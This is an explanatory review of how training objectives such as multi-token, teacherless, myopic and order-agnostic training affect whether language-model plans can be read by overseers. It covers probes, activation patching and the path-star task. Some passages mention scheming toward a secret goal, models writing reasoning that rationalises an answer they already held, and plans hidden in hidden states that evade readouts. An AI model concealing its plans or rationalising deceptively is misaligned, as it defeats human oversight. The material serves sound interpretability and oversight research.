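# Training objectives beyond next-token prediction and whether they make language model plans easier to inspect

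## What a language model's plan is and what inspecting one requires

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it does better on a training objective. For most large models the main objective is next-token prediction, in which developers show the model the beginning of a text and adjust it to give a higher probability to what comes next. Researchers have also trained models to predict several upcoming words at once, to predict a summary of what lies ahead, to write a goal before starting the text itself, or to compute a few steps ahead without writing anything down.

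Much of the work on training objectives beyond next-token prediction aims at better or faster models, but it also matters for oversight. A model can plan where a text is going without writing the plan down, and a person who monitors only the text will miss it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) connects such unwritten planning to scheming, in which a model works toward a secret goal. If a training objective put the plan where people could read it, they could check it. Whether any objective does this depends on what counts as a plan.

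### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens. Given some context, a model returns each token's probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. In the example, appending "all" raises the probability of "the" to 0.77.

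A language model turns the context into probabilities through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, every token position has its own vector, which each layer updates. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,376 numbers, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces 1,240 hidden states, or about 6.7 million unlabeled numbers.

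Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier positions into later ones. A hidden state at the end of a poem's first line can therefore contain information about the second line only if the model can infer it from the first.

At the top of the model, an output head turns the last hidden state into probabilities. (Output heads are unrelated to attention heads.) The layers below the output head form the trunk, and developers can attach several output heads to one trunk.

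### The next-token loss and teacher forcing

Training needs a number that says how badly the model did. For next-token prediction it is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that stands at position $t$ in the training text. If the text really does go on with "all", to which the model gave 0.44, that position adds about 0.82 to the loss. Had the text gone on with a token at 0.08, the position would have added about 2.53. Training changes the parameters in whatever direction brings the sum down.

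The tokens to the right of the bar, $x_1$ to $x_{t-1}$, always come from the training text, even when the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. For example, if the training text is "So long and thanks for all" and the model would have put "your" after "for", it still receives "all" at the next position.

During generation, by contrast, the model continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask readers to distinguish generation from teacher-forced training, since critics of next-token prediction often conflate them. A familiar criticism is that small errors compound during generation. If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 0.86. This criticism assumes that training produced a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan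 criticize the training itself, arguing that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to look ahead.

The next-token loss does not rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a good enough next-token predictor can match any distribution over texts, including texts by people who planned every line. Training could also lead to planning. Each term of the loss scores a single token, but later positions use earlier hidden states through attention, so training also shapes those earlier states to help with later predictions. Experiments have to measure how much information about future tokens those states contain.

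### When a forecast is a plan

Suppose a language model is given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and completes the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." It could have produced this same line in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls improvisation and planning. An improvising model writes plausible words one after another and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. A planning model chooses "night" early, then picks "dawn" and "end" because they lead to it.

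So the definition has to refer to what happens inside. A hidden state holds a plan when it meets two conditions:

1. The state encodes a token that comes later.
2. Changing the state changes tokens that the model writes before that later token.

If a state meets only the first condition, an observer can use it to forecast later text, but the information about that text may not affect the words the model writes before it.

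The second condition excludes cases where a model's hidden states encode later tokens but the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could predict its tokens far ahead from its hidden states, but it plans nothing. Their other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". The hidden state at "Texas" may well encode "Austin", and erasing that information may even stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the model has to write "an" rather than "a" only because of the word that follows. If removing "accountant" from the hidden state makes "an" less likely, the state held a very short plan.

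Published definitions share this outline but differ in strictness. Hanna and Ameisen make the first condition stricter by requiring the state to cause the later token, so successfully predicting that token from the state is not enough. Nainani and colleagues make the second stricter. When they suppress a component of the hidden state, the very next token must change, at least one other token before the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output. Results sometimes seem to conflict because the same model can count as planning under one team's test but as improvising under another's.

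### Probes, activation patching and steering

A probe is a small model trained to extract one piece of information from hidden states. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector and turns the result into probabilities over tokens. They had models complete 1,000 couplets, recorded the hidden states at the line break, and trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model later wrote. When tested on 200 more couplets in the largest models, these probes did much better than probes at positions inside the second line. In the example, a reader with such a probe could often predict a word like "night" before the model had written any of the second line.

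The main weakness of probes is that they can find information the model does not use. For example, attention heads may copy the sound of "fright" into the hidden state at the line break right after it, without any later step using that information. A flexible probe may also learn to solve the task by itself from its own training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) collects the published criticisms that probe scores shift with the size of the probe and the amount of data, and that a high score can come from superficial cues in the context.

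Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on two prompts and replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Ma and Rui paired the "fright" line with the same line ending in "fear". They replaced the state at the line break in the "fright" run with the one from the "fear" run, let the model continue, and counted the lines that now rhymed with "fear". In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the swap had almost no effect. Even when they replaced the states of every layer at the line break, only 1 in 100 completions across five such pairs took the new rhyme. The same swap at the last word of the first line redirected 76 in 100. Qwen3-32B was evidently using the rhyme word itself. A probe could read the information at the line break, but that information predicted the rhyme and had little effect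 on it. Of the fourteen models they tested, only Gemma-3-27B followed the state at the line break, in 67 of 100 completions.

Ma and Rui counted only end rhymes, not changes to the words in between. Still, a state that cannot change the rhyme is very unlikely to be guiding the line toward it. Their positive result also leaves a doubt, because a model that responds to an inserted state may not rely on that state when nobody intervenes.

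Steering adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states for lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added the resulting vector, scaled by 1.5, at a single token. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with it, as the second condition requires.

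Maar and colleagues measured that effect over many lines by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model predict the missing word. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line to rhyme with. If the middle words of a line prepare its ending, the model should produce the intended rhyme more often than chance, including in steered lines.

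The right steering strength is hard to set. Steering that is too weak has no effect, and steering that is too strong can produce gibberish, which reflects general disruption rather than disruption of a plan specifically. Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say". They do the same when the target word already appears in the prompt, since the model may then only be attending to a word it has read.

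### Where a plan can sit

A language model trained in the ordinary way can hold a plan only in its hidden states. Maar and colleagues call such a plan implicit, and call a plan explicit when it is part of the model's output. Inspecting an implicit plan requires a readout, which is any procedure that turns internal states into a human-readable statement about the future. A probe is one kind of readout, subject to the doubts just described.

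A developer can also add a head to the trunk and train it to predict a later token, such as the one four places ahead. Its output is easy to read because it is already in words. But the head that generates the text does not use that output, so editing it does not change the text unless the developer feeds the prediction back into the model. Without that feedback, the second condition fails. The added head predicts from a hidden state, which may or may not contain a plan.

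A model can also write its plan in the text, as an outline or a goal, and continue from there. Anyone can read a written plan, and the model can attend to it at every later position, so the plan can influence the rest of the text. The model may still not follow it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote out reasoning that rationalised it. In those cases the model had the answer in its hidden states before it wrote the reasoning that led up to it. To test whether a written plan matters, a researcher can edit it and see whether the text that follows changes.

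### Four requirements for an inspectable plan

Inspecting a plan requires a form that a person can read, such as the word "night" output by a probe, rather than a vector of 5,376 numbers. Some methods tell researchers a good deal about planning without producing a readable plan. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, for example, compress hidden states into a small set of codes and measure how much information early states share with later ones. This shows how far ahead the shared information extends on average over a dataset, but they acknowledge that the method cannot interpret an individual prompt.

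The plan has to influence the output, as the second condition already requires, but influence comes in degrees. Even in Gemma-3-27B, about a third of the completions did not use the rhyme that Ma and Rui inserted at the line break. An overseer who trusted the reading at the line break would often, but not always, be right about the rhyme.

A plan also has to extend far enough ahead to be useful to an overseer. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" comes next is planning only one word ahead. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, and probes could identify it at the break. In ordinary prose, probes aimed eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Rhyme is a favourable case because the form dictates where the important word will fall and roughly how it will sound. An overseer who wants to know where a page of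 reasoning is heading needs to see far more than eight tokens ahead, in text that has no rhyme scheme.

Last, the readout has to include nearly everything that matters in the plan. This is probably the hardest requirement to check, because patching and steering test only what a readout contains. Some omissions are harmless. Hanna and Ameisen found that only a modest share of the influence on the choice between "a" and "an" ran through the components that represented the planned word, and they expect that much of the rest came from components that promote both articles. But a readout of "sort the list" can be accurate and have real influence, and still be of little use if the model is also about to delete the original.

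A new training objective could improve a plan on all four counts. It could also produce a readable forecast while the model still makes its decisions in the trunk, or train the model to write goals that it then ignores. Each objective therefore needs to be tested for whether it makes plans more readable or only moves them to another part of the model. An early comparison gives some reason for caution. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that how far ahead a model's hidden states reach depends mostly on the task, and only weakly on whether the model was trained to predict one token or several.

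## How teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead

The next-token loss permits planning, but a model may still fail to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this failure with a small puzzle. Models trained on it with teacher forcing got every training example right but did no better than guessing on new ones, even though a short chain of lookups solves the puzzle. Much of the later work on other training objectives cites this result, and some of it disputes what the result means.

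### Errors in generation and failures in learning

If a model's only problem is that errors compound during generation, it has learned to plan but executes its plans badly. At each step it gives a high probability to a token that fits a good plan, so a program wrapped around the model could check the output, back up after a mistake and try again.

The chain-rule defence of next-token prediction also concerns only expressiveness, meaning what a large enough model could represent. It doesn't establish that training will find the best predictor the model can represent.

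People still mix these points up. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, credit Bachmann and Nagarajan with the observation that the likeliest next token may not begin the likeliest whole sequence. That is true, but it is a problem with choosing tokens greedily during generation, and it would remain if training had gone perfectly. (Their survey does describe the training failure correctly a little later.)

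### The path-star task

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms leave one start node. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal.

Suppose a graph has two arms, 3-7-2 and 3-6-0, with start 3 and goal 0. The prompt lists the edges in random order, perhaps 6→0, 3→7, 7→2, 3→6, and then gives 3 and 0. The correct answer is 3, 6, 0.

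Under teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each token of this answer from the prompt and the correct earlier tokens. The 3 is easy, since the prompt names the start. To predict 0, the model finds the one edge that leaves 6, the previous token, and copies its other end. It doesn't need the goal for this step. Only the 6 requires a choice, because two edges leave node 3 and the edge list alone doesn't determine which is correct.

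Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but stopped tapping when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer. The revealed part of the answer is the cue here. More data would not remove the shortcut, because it works on every example.

In a graph this small, the model can find 6 with a single lookup backward from the goal, 0, because 6 is the only node between the start and the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan exclude such short arms from their argument. Suppose instead that the arms are 3-7-2-9-4 and 3-6-0-8-1, and the goal is 1. The model now has to go back from 1 to 8, from 8 to 0 and from 0 to 6 before it writes the 6. Given the correct prefix, each of the later nodes 0, 8 and 1 still takes only a single lookup.

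Per-token accuracy would make this failure look mild. On new graphs of this size, a model that has learned only the shortcut gets four of the five tokens right every time and the other one right half the time, so its accuracy under teacher forcing is 90%. But when it generates the path without teacher forcing, it reaches the goal in only half the graphs. With ten arms of the same length, it would still get 82% of tokens right under teacher forcing but would reach the goal in only one graph in ten.

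### Why the first node is so hard to learn

A model that had to produce 6, 0, 8, 1 from the prompt alone might first learn that 8 comes just before the goal, then that 0 comes before 8, and so on back to the start. With teacher forcing, the model quickly learns the shortcut instead, and once it predicts the later nodes correctly, their loss is close to zero. Those nodes then stop affecting the parameters, and the only remaining training signal comes from the first node.

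That signal is all-or-nothing. Suppose training has to assemble a procedure from several small steps, each chosen from a set of candidates. One candidate might be "find this node in the edge list and output the token one place before it", and another might be "output the token two places before it". Only one candidate follows an edge backward. If the procedure gets one step wrong, it ends up somewhere arbitrary, and correct later steps can't repair the error. A procedure with two correct steps out of three therefore scores about as badly as one with none, so training has no gradient to follow.

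Bachmann and Nagarajan state that learning from the first node alone then takes time exponential in the number of steps. With $|C|$ candidates per step and $l$ steps, there are $|C|^l$ procedures to search. Ten candidates and three steps give 1,000 procedures, which is manageable, but eighteen steps, as in an arm of twenty nodes, give $10^{18}$.

The proposition depends on assumptions, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list several cases where it may not apply. A model that has already seen similar problems solved step by step may start close to the right procedure. A model biased toward repeating one step throughout has only $|C|$ options to try. If the graphs are small enough relative to the training set, the model can memorise answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan also say they have no formal proof of the wider argument about teacher forcing.

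### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer that they trained from scratch; GPT-2 large, a 36-layer model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text; and Mamba, a recurrent architecture that doesn't use attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs, with node names drawn from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs, so no test path was longer than those in training.

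With $d$ arms, a model that picks one at random succeeds $1/d$ of the time, and all three models stayed near that figure. GPT-Mini got 49.8% on two arms of five nodes and 19.1% on five arms of five nodes. Mamba got 48.5% and 20.2%. To rule out improvement later in training, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that took less compute to train for up to 500 passes through the data.

To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers made them start down a wrong arm. In the example above, this would mean starting the model's answer with 3, 7 when the goal lies on the other arm. On graphs with two, five or ten arms, the models followed the wrong arm to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whereas a model that tracked the goal might have reacted to the wrong turn. On graphs with twenty arms the figure was zero, but those models had trouble fitting even the training data.

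Another test distinguished this failure from compounding errors. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed almost all the paths, even when the arms were forty nodes long. So the model goes wrong when choosing the first node. They conclude that no checking program could recover a plan from such a model. A checker could still solve these puzzles by having the model follow one arm after another until it reached the goal, but then the checker would be doing the search.

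In another experiment, GPT-2 large was trained to predict only the first node. Removing the later nodes did not help, though it should have if the shortcut were steering training toward a bad solution. The first node is therefore hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut does harm because the model uses it to predict the later nodes, which then no longer provide the supervision that could have made the first node easier.

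### Taking the shortcut away

Two changes to training let models solve the puzzle. The first reverses the target path, so the model learns to write it from goal to start, as 1, 8, 0, 6, 3. Exactly one edge leads into each node on the arm, so the model can predict each next node by looking up that edge.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but hides the answer. Teacher forcing would give the model 3, 6, 0, 8 as input. Teacherless training replaces each of these nodes with the same dummy token, so the model must predict every node from the graph, the start and the goal alone. At test time, the model again receives dummy tokens instead of its own output. Other researchers had proposed this method to speed up generation. It is a form of multi-token prediction because the model must predict several upcoming tokens without being given the ones in between.

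The two changes produced quite different results for GPT-2 large. Path lengths include the start node. The numbers are the percentage of new graphs solved or, where the first node was the only target, the percentage of first nodes predicted correctly.

| Graph | Random guess | Next-token | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
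| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversal made the task easy for nearly every model and graph. Teacherless training worked for GPT-2 large on the easier graphs, for GPT-Mini only on the graph with two arms of five nodes, and for Mamba on none. In most failures, the model could not fit even its training data, probably because there was no longer an easy way to do so.

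Where teacherless training worked, GPT-2 large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, so it apparently learned to work backward without being told to. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected this order because the node just before the goal is the easiest to find from the prompt. They found a weaker effect of the same kind in three-digit addition, where a teacherless model needed fewer examples than one trained in the standard way, and a model that wrote the digits in reverse needed fewer still.

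They also suspect that teacher forcing harms story-writing. A plot twist may depend on a backstory that the reader learns only later, so an author has to settle the backstory first. A model that sees the earlier events while learning to predict the backstory could get it by simple deduction and never learn that the backstory shaped those events. They did not test this conjecture or very large language models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text at all.

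### Frydenlund's objection: too much supervision

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that whether models can learn the puzzle depends much more on small details than the original experiments suggested. The models were small decoder-only transformers, which read from left to right like GPT-2. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training to prevent memorisation and placed the start and goal before the edge list. The models still could not learn the standard task, even when the whole graph had only nine nodes. Several small modifications made it learnable.

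The easiest method to understand changes only which node the prompt names. The standard prompt always names the last node of the correct arm, but Frydenlund named a random node from that arm and still asked for the arm as the answer. In the arm 3-6-0-8-1, reaching 6 requires one step back if the prompt names 0, two if it names 8, and three if it names 1. The model can learn the one-step case first and build on it. At test time, the prompt always names the last node, as before.

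The shortcut is still available in this version, since teacher forcing still reveals the correct earlier nodes. Frydenlund concludes that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary, and that the model needs training examples that break the problem into smaller versions of itself. Frydenlund describes the original task as having adulterated supervision because revealing the earlier nodes lets the model predict every later node by looking up one edge, so those predictions don't train it to do the longer backward search.

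On this account, other modifications worked for the same reason. Training on graphs of different sizes gives the model short arms as well as long ones. Masking some of the revealed nodes, or replacing them with random ones, forces the model to look several edges away. Even training on branching trees and testing on path-star graphs worked, although training directly on path-star graphs did not. Frydenlund also tried a loss that ranks all the remaining path nodes above other nodes, and nearer path nodes above farther ones. Unlike the other fixes, this loss changes the next-token objective.

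In every case, success declined as the graphs gained arms or the arms grew longer. The random-node method was also sensitive to the set-up, succeeding in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original experiments (a fixed training set, 100 possible node names and the question after the graph). Another team had tried it earlier and reported failure. Frydenlund has therefore shown that next-token training can solve small versions of the task, which refutes a claim that it is impossible, but not that it solves the task well.

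Frydenlund goes further and doubts that the puzzle measures planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list every arm's first node paired with its last node, in sorted order. This requires no choice between arms, because the list includes all of them. Models still learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could list the first nodes in the right order but could not match them to the right ends. The hard part seems to be following an arm through a shuffled list of edges, whether or not the model must then choose an arm.

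A new objective's success on path-star graphs is therefore weak evidence that it improves planning in general, and Frydenlund advises against using the task to compare methods. Researchers still use it this way. For example, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every path-star shape tested.

The two explanations have more in common than the dispute suggests. Both hold that once a model learns the shortcut, the rest of the answer gives it almost no help in learning to predict the first node, and Bachmann and Nagarajan had already acknowledged that step-by-step experience could help a model overcome the failure. They differ mainly on how widespread the failure is. Frydenlund's results suggest it is less likely in ordinary text, where easy and hard versions of the same problem tend to occur side by side, but neither side has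 tested this directly. Researchers have since used binary trees to test whether the shortcut explains the whole failure.

### When the graph is in the weights

The puzzle also becomes learnable if the model memorises the graph instead of reading it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on one very large path-star graph with fixed node names. Some training examples showed individual edges, in both directions. Others gave the end of an arm as input and the path to it as the target. They tested the models on held-out arms, whose edges the models had seen only one at a time.

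Next-token training succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Accuracy reached as high as 100% even when the first node was the only path-finding target, which should be hopeless according to the search argument. The same architecture still failed when the graph was in the prompt.

The way the models stored the edges explains this. A language model represents each token as a vector, and in these models the vectors of nodes on the same arm ended up pointing in similar directions. To choose the first node, the model only has to find the neighbour of the start whose vector best matches the goal's. This replaces a chain of up to ten lookups with one comparison. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors so that training could not arrange them this way, the models failed.

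The exponential search is a problem for models that have to chain the steps together, but training can sometimes produce a representation that makes the chain unnecessary. This also complicates inspection, because a model that picks the right arm by similarity doesn't have to work out the nodes in between. A readout that looks for those nodes in order may find nothing even when the model chooses correctly.

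### Training on every order

The chain rule can factor the probability of a sequence in any token order. For two tokens, $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ and $p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ describe the same distribution, and a sequence of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such factorizations. Next-token training uses only the left-to-right one. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that a model can therefore predict very well in the order it was trained on and poorly in others. For example, if it has read that Paris is the capital of France only in sentences that put Paris first, it may be able to name the country when given Paris but not the capital when given France.

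Their remedy is a factorization-agnostic objective, which trains the model to predict any part of a text from any other part. For each example, training draws a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and hides that fraction of the tokens at random, and the model learns to predict them. Depending on which tokens are hidden, the model may have to predict the next token, the previous one or a distant one. Teacherless training covers only the case where the whole answer is hidden.

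On a path-star task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, training with random masking reached 100% and next-token training reached 50%. Adding reversed copies of the training sequences to next-token training gave 49%. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because their reversed models also wrote their answers backward. Learning to write a path from the goal doesn't seem to help a model write it from the start. The success of random masking fits Frydenlund's account, since different masks vary how much of the arm the model must work out.

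Kitouni and colleagues' objective gives the model a harder learning problem. In their tests of small models on facts from Wikipedia passages, the objective raised accuracy from 4.3% to 7.9% when the question ran against the order of the passage, but lowered it from 14% to 11% when the question followed that order.

The objective is attractive for inspection because a person could ask a model trained this way to fill in a late position first and read the prediction as an ordinary token, without a probe. But the prediction would be a forecast, and the experiments don't show that the model relies on the same prediction when it writes the earlier tokens.

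### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star graph has one correct path, but *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with many acceptable answers, where a model should also produce varied and original ones. It gives the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first, because it connects shoes with spies.

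One of their tasks reduces this to a graph of parents and children, in which the model must write two children and then the parent they share. Each token would follow easily from the one before it if the parent came first, but because the children come first, the model has to choose a parent before it writes anything. Another task asks for three nodes that are all connected to one another, which requires coordination whatever order the model writes them in. Nagarajan and colleagues sampled many outputs from each model and measured the share that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data.

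Teacherless training of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model raised this share on all four tasks and reduced copying from the training data. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence over several rounds of refinement, also did better than next-token models. The gap is smaller than on path-star graphs. Next-token models learn these tasks, but less well from the same data, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe as data inefficiency rather than impossibility. But the gap appears even when the model has to look only two tokens ahead, and reversing the text does not always fix it.

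In open-ended tasks, a model may not have a definite plan before it starts writing. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Before the first child in the family task, many parents may still be possible, and the random draw then narrows them down. A readout at that point could at best show a range of options. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained models with a random string before each example, and found that the models could then give varied answers even when they always chose the most likely token. They conjecture that the string leads the model to settle on one idea before it writes. If so, there would be a definite plan to read earlier.

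### Absent plans and hidden plans

In the earlier example, the teacher-forced model has arms 3-7-2-9-4 and 3-6-0-8-1 and the goal 1. When it writes its first node after 3, it picks 7 or 6 without regard to the goal, so there is no plan behind that choice for a readout to recover. A flexible probe might still output 6, since the prompt contains the whole graph and the probe could learn to solve the puzzle itself. It would then report a sensible route to the goal even though the model takes the wrong arm half the time.

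Once the model has written the first node, 7, an observer can predict 2, 9 and 4 with near certainty. The model is just following edges at this point, even though it looks purposeful. None of the later nodes influenced its choice of 7, so this is a forecast without a plan in the sense defined earlier.

A teacherless model doesn't see its own answer, so Bachmann and Nagarajan reason that, to solve the puzzle, it must compute the whole path and store it in its hidden states before it outputs the first node. Those hidden states therefore probably contain a plan that a readout could find but that the output would not reveal in advance. They inferred that the path was stored from the structure of the task and the order in which the model learned the nodes, and did not extract it from the hidden states.

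With reversed targets, the model writes its working in the text, so a person can read 1, 8, 0, 6, 3 and check every step against the edge list. But someone had to know beforehand which order made the task easy. Nobody knows such an order for a story or an argument, and reversing ordinary text makes it harder for models to predict, according to work that Bachmann and Nagarajan cite.

On path-star graphs, accuracy is enough to distinguish an absent plan from a hidden one. A model whose accuracy stays at $1/d$ is guessing, while one that succeeds on new graphs must have used the goal somehow. Ordinary prose has no such baseline. If a probe finds no planned ending when a model is halfway through a story, the model may not have settled on one, or the probe may have missed it. The second possibility is realistic because ordinary next-token models do plan ahead in some settings. The difference matters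 a lot to an overseer, since a model that has no aim cannot be concealing one. Teacherless training made GPT-2 large better at looking ahead, and in doing so probably created a plan that a person could not see by reading the output.

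## The plans that next-token training already produces

Ordinary language models plan to some extent, although the next-token loss scores only one token at a time. To judge whether another objective makes plans more readable than ordinary training does, researchers first need to know what a next-token model plans and how much of that a person can read.

### Why the loss rewards preparation

The loss on a later token also trains the earlier hidden states that attention reads. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", training adjusts the computation at "records" partly to predict the next token, "is", and partly to help predict "accountant" a few tokens later.

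Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as the model uses them at position $i$. (The parameters are the same at every position, and the index only keeps track of where the model used them.) The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

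$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the model's prediction at position $i$, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction.

These later terms reward the model for preparing, but hidden states could also help later predictions by accident. In what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, the model computes something useless for the next token because it will help predict later ones. For example, it might work out a sum while it is still writing "The answer is". Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later. After "The chef opened the oven and", a feature that represents the kitchen setting helps predict the next word and will still help ten words later.

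To separate the two, they trained models with the $j > i$ terms removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, so it can follow breadcrumbs, but no later loss ever shapes those states. If it predicts much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must have been pre-caching. (Their proof that this procedure yields a truly myopic model assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have, so for real models the argument is only a heuristic.)

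### Strong preparation in arithmetic, little in prose

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. A two-layer transformer reads random numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and usually has to output the number it has just read. With probability $p$, which a second input signals, it has to output this instead:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The efficient method is to compute and store the sine of each number as it arrives, then add the stored sines when a sum is needed. But each sine is useless at the position where the model computes it.

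Ordinary models learned to compute sines in advance even when $p$ was 0.01, which gives each sine about a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary model's loss, scaled by $p$, was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 that a model gets by always answering zero. A linear probe could read the sine from the ordinary model's first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because it is linear and $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ are almost uncorrelated.

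Multiplication gave a similar result. An ordinary model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, and a myopic one 26%. In another experiment, the researchers padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. With longer padding, the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, but the ordinary model's improved. The ordinary model probably used the positions of the extra zeros to work on the product, although a person reading the text there would see only zeros.

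The effect was much smaller in prose. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on web text. The ordinary model reached an average loss of 3.28 per token and the myopic model 3.40, while a model that could not read any earlier position reached 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also trained a model that was optimized at each position only to predict the next token but could read the ordinary model's earlier states, and it reached 3.26. So helping later tokens raises the ordinary model's next-token loss by only about 0.02.

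That favours the breadcrumbs explanation, at least in small models. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of undoing it. All the prose experiments also used 64-token training sequences, which are too short to reward preparation over a page.

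A model that only leaves breadcrumbs can still have plans. At "is" in the accountant sentence, working out "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as the next token, so even myopic training would reinforce that computation. Myopic training removes the incentive for preparation that helps only with later tokens, such as choosing a rhyme eight tokens ahead when the choice hardly affects the next word.

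Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position would serve to predict the next token. Myopic training would limit hidden planning rather than reveal it. Judging by their results, it would reduce performance only slightly in small models trained on prose, but greatly in arithmetic.

### Reading several tokens from one hidden state

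A model's hidden states may allow a person to forecast what it will write, whether or not the model prepares deliberately. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read several later tokens from a single hidden state, and knew of no earlier work on this. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". It needs the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and they wanted to know whether that state also contains information about "York".

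Researchers tried linear probes and also tried copying the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information. This method uses the model's own later layers to decode the state, so it can recover information that a linear probe cannot. Ordinary prompts didn't work very well. The best version replaced the prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the content of the copied state.

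With these trained vectors, the readout predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy at the best layers, compared with 20.1% for guessing from the frequencies of word pairs. The next token was easiest to read at the last layer, and the tokens after it in the middle layers.

Pal and colleagues turned the method into a display with a forecast for every layer and position. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the display shows the forecast from the last word's hidden states changing from places such as Australia in early layers to "Back to the Future" in later ones, as the model identifies the character.

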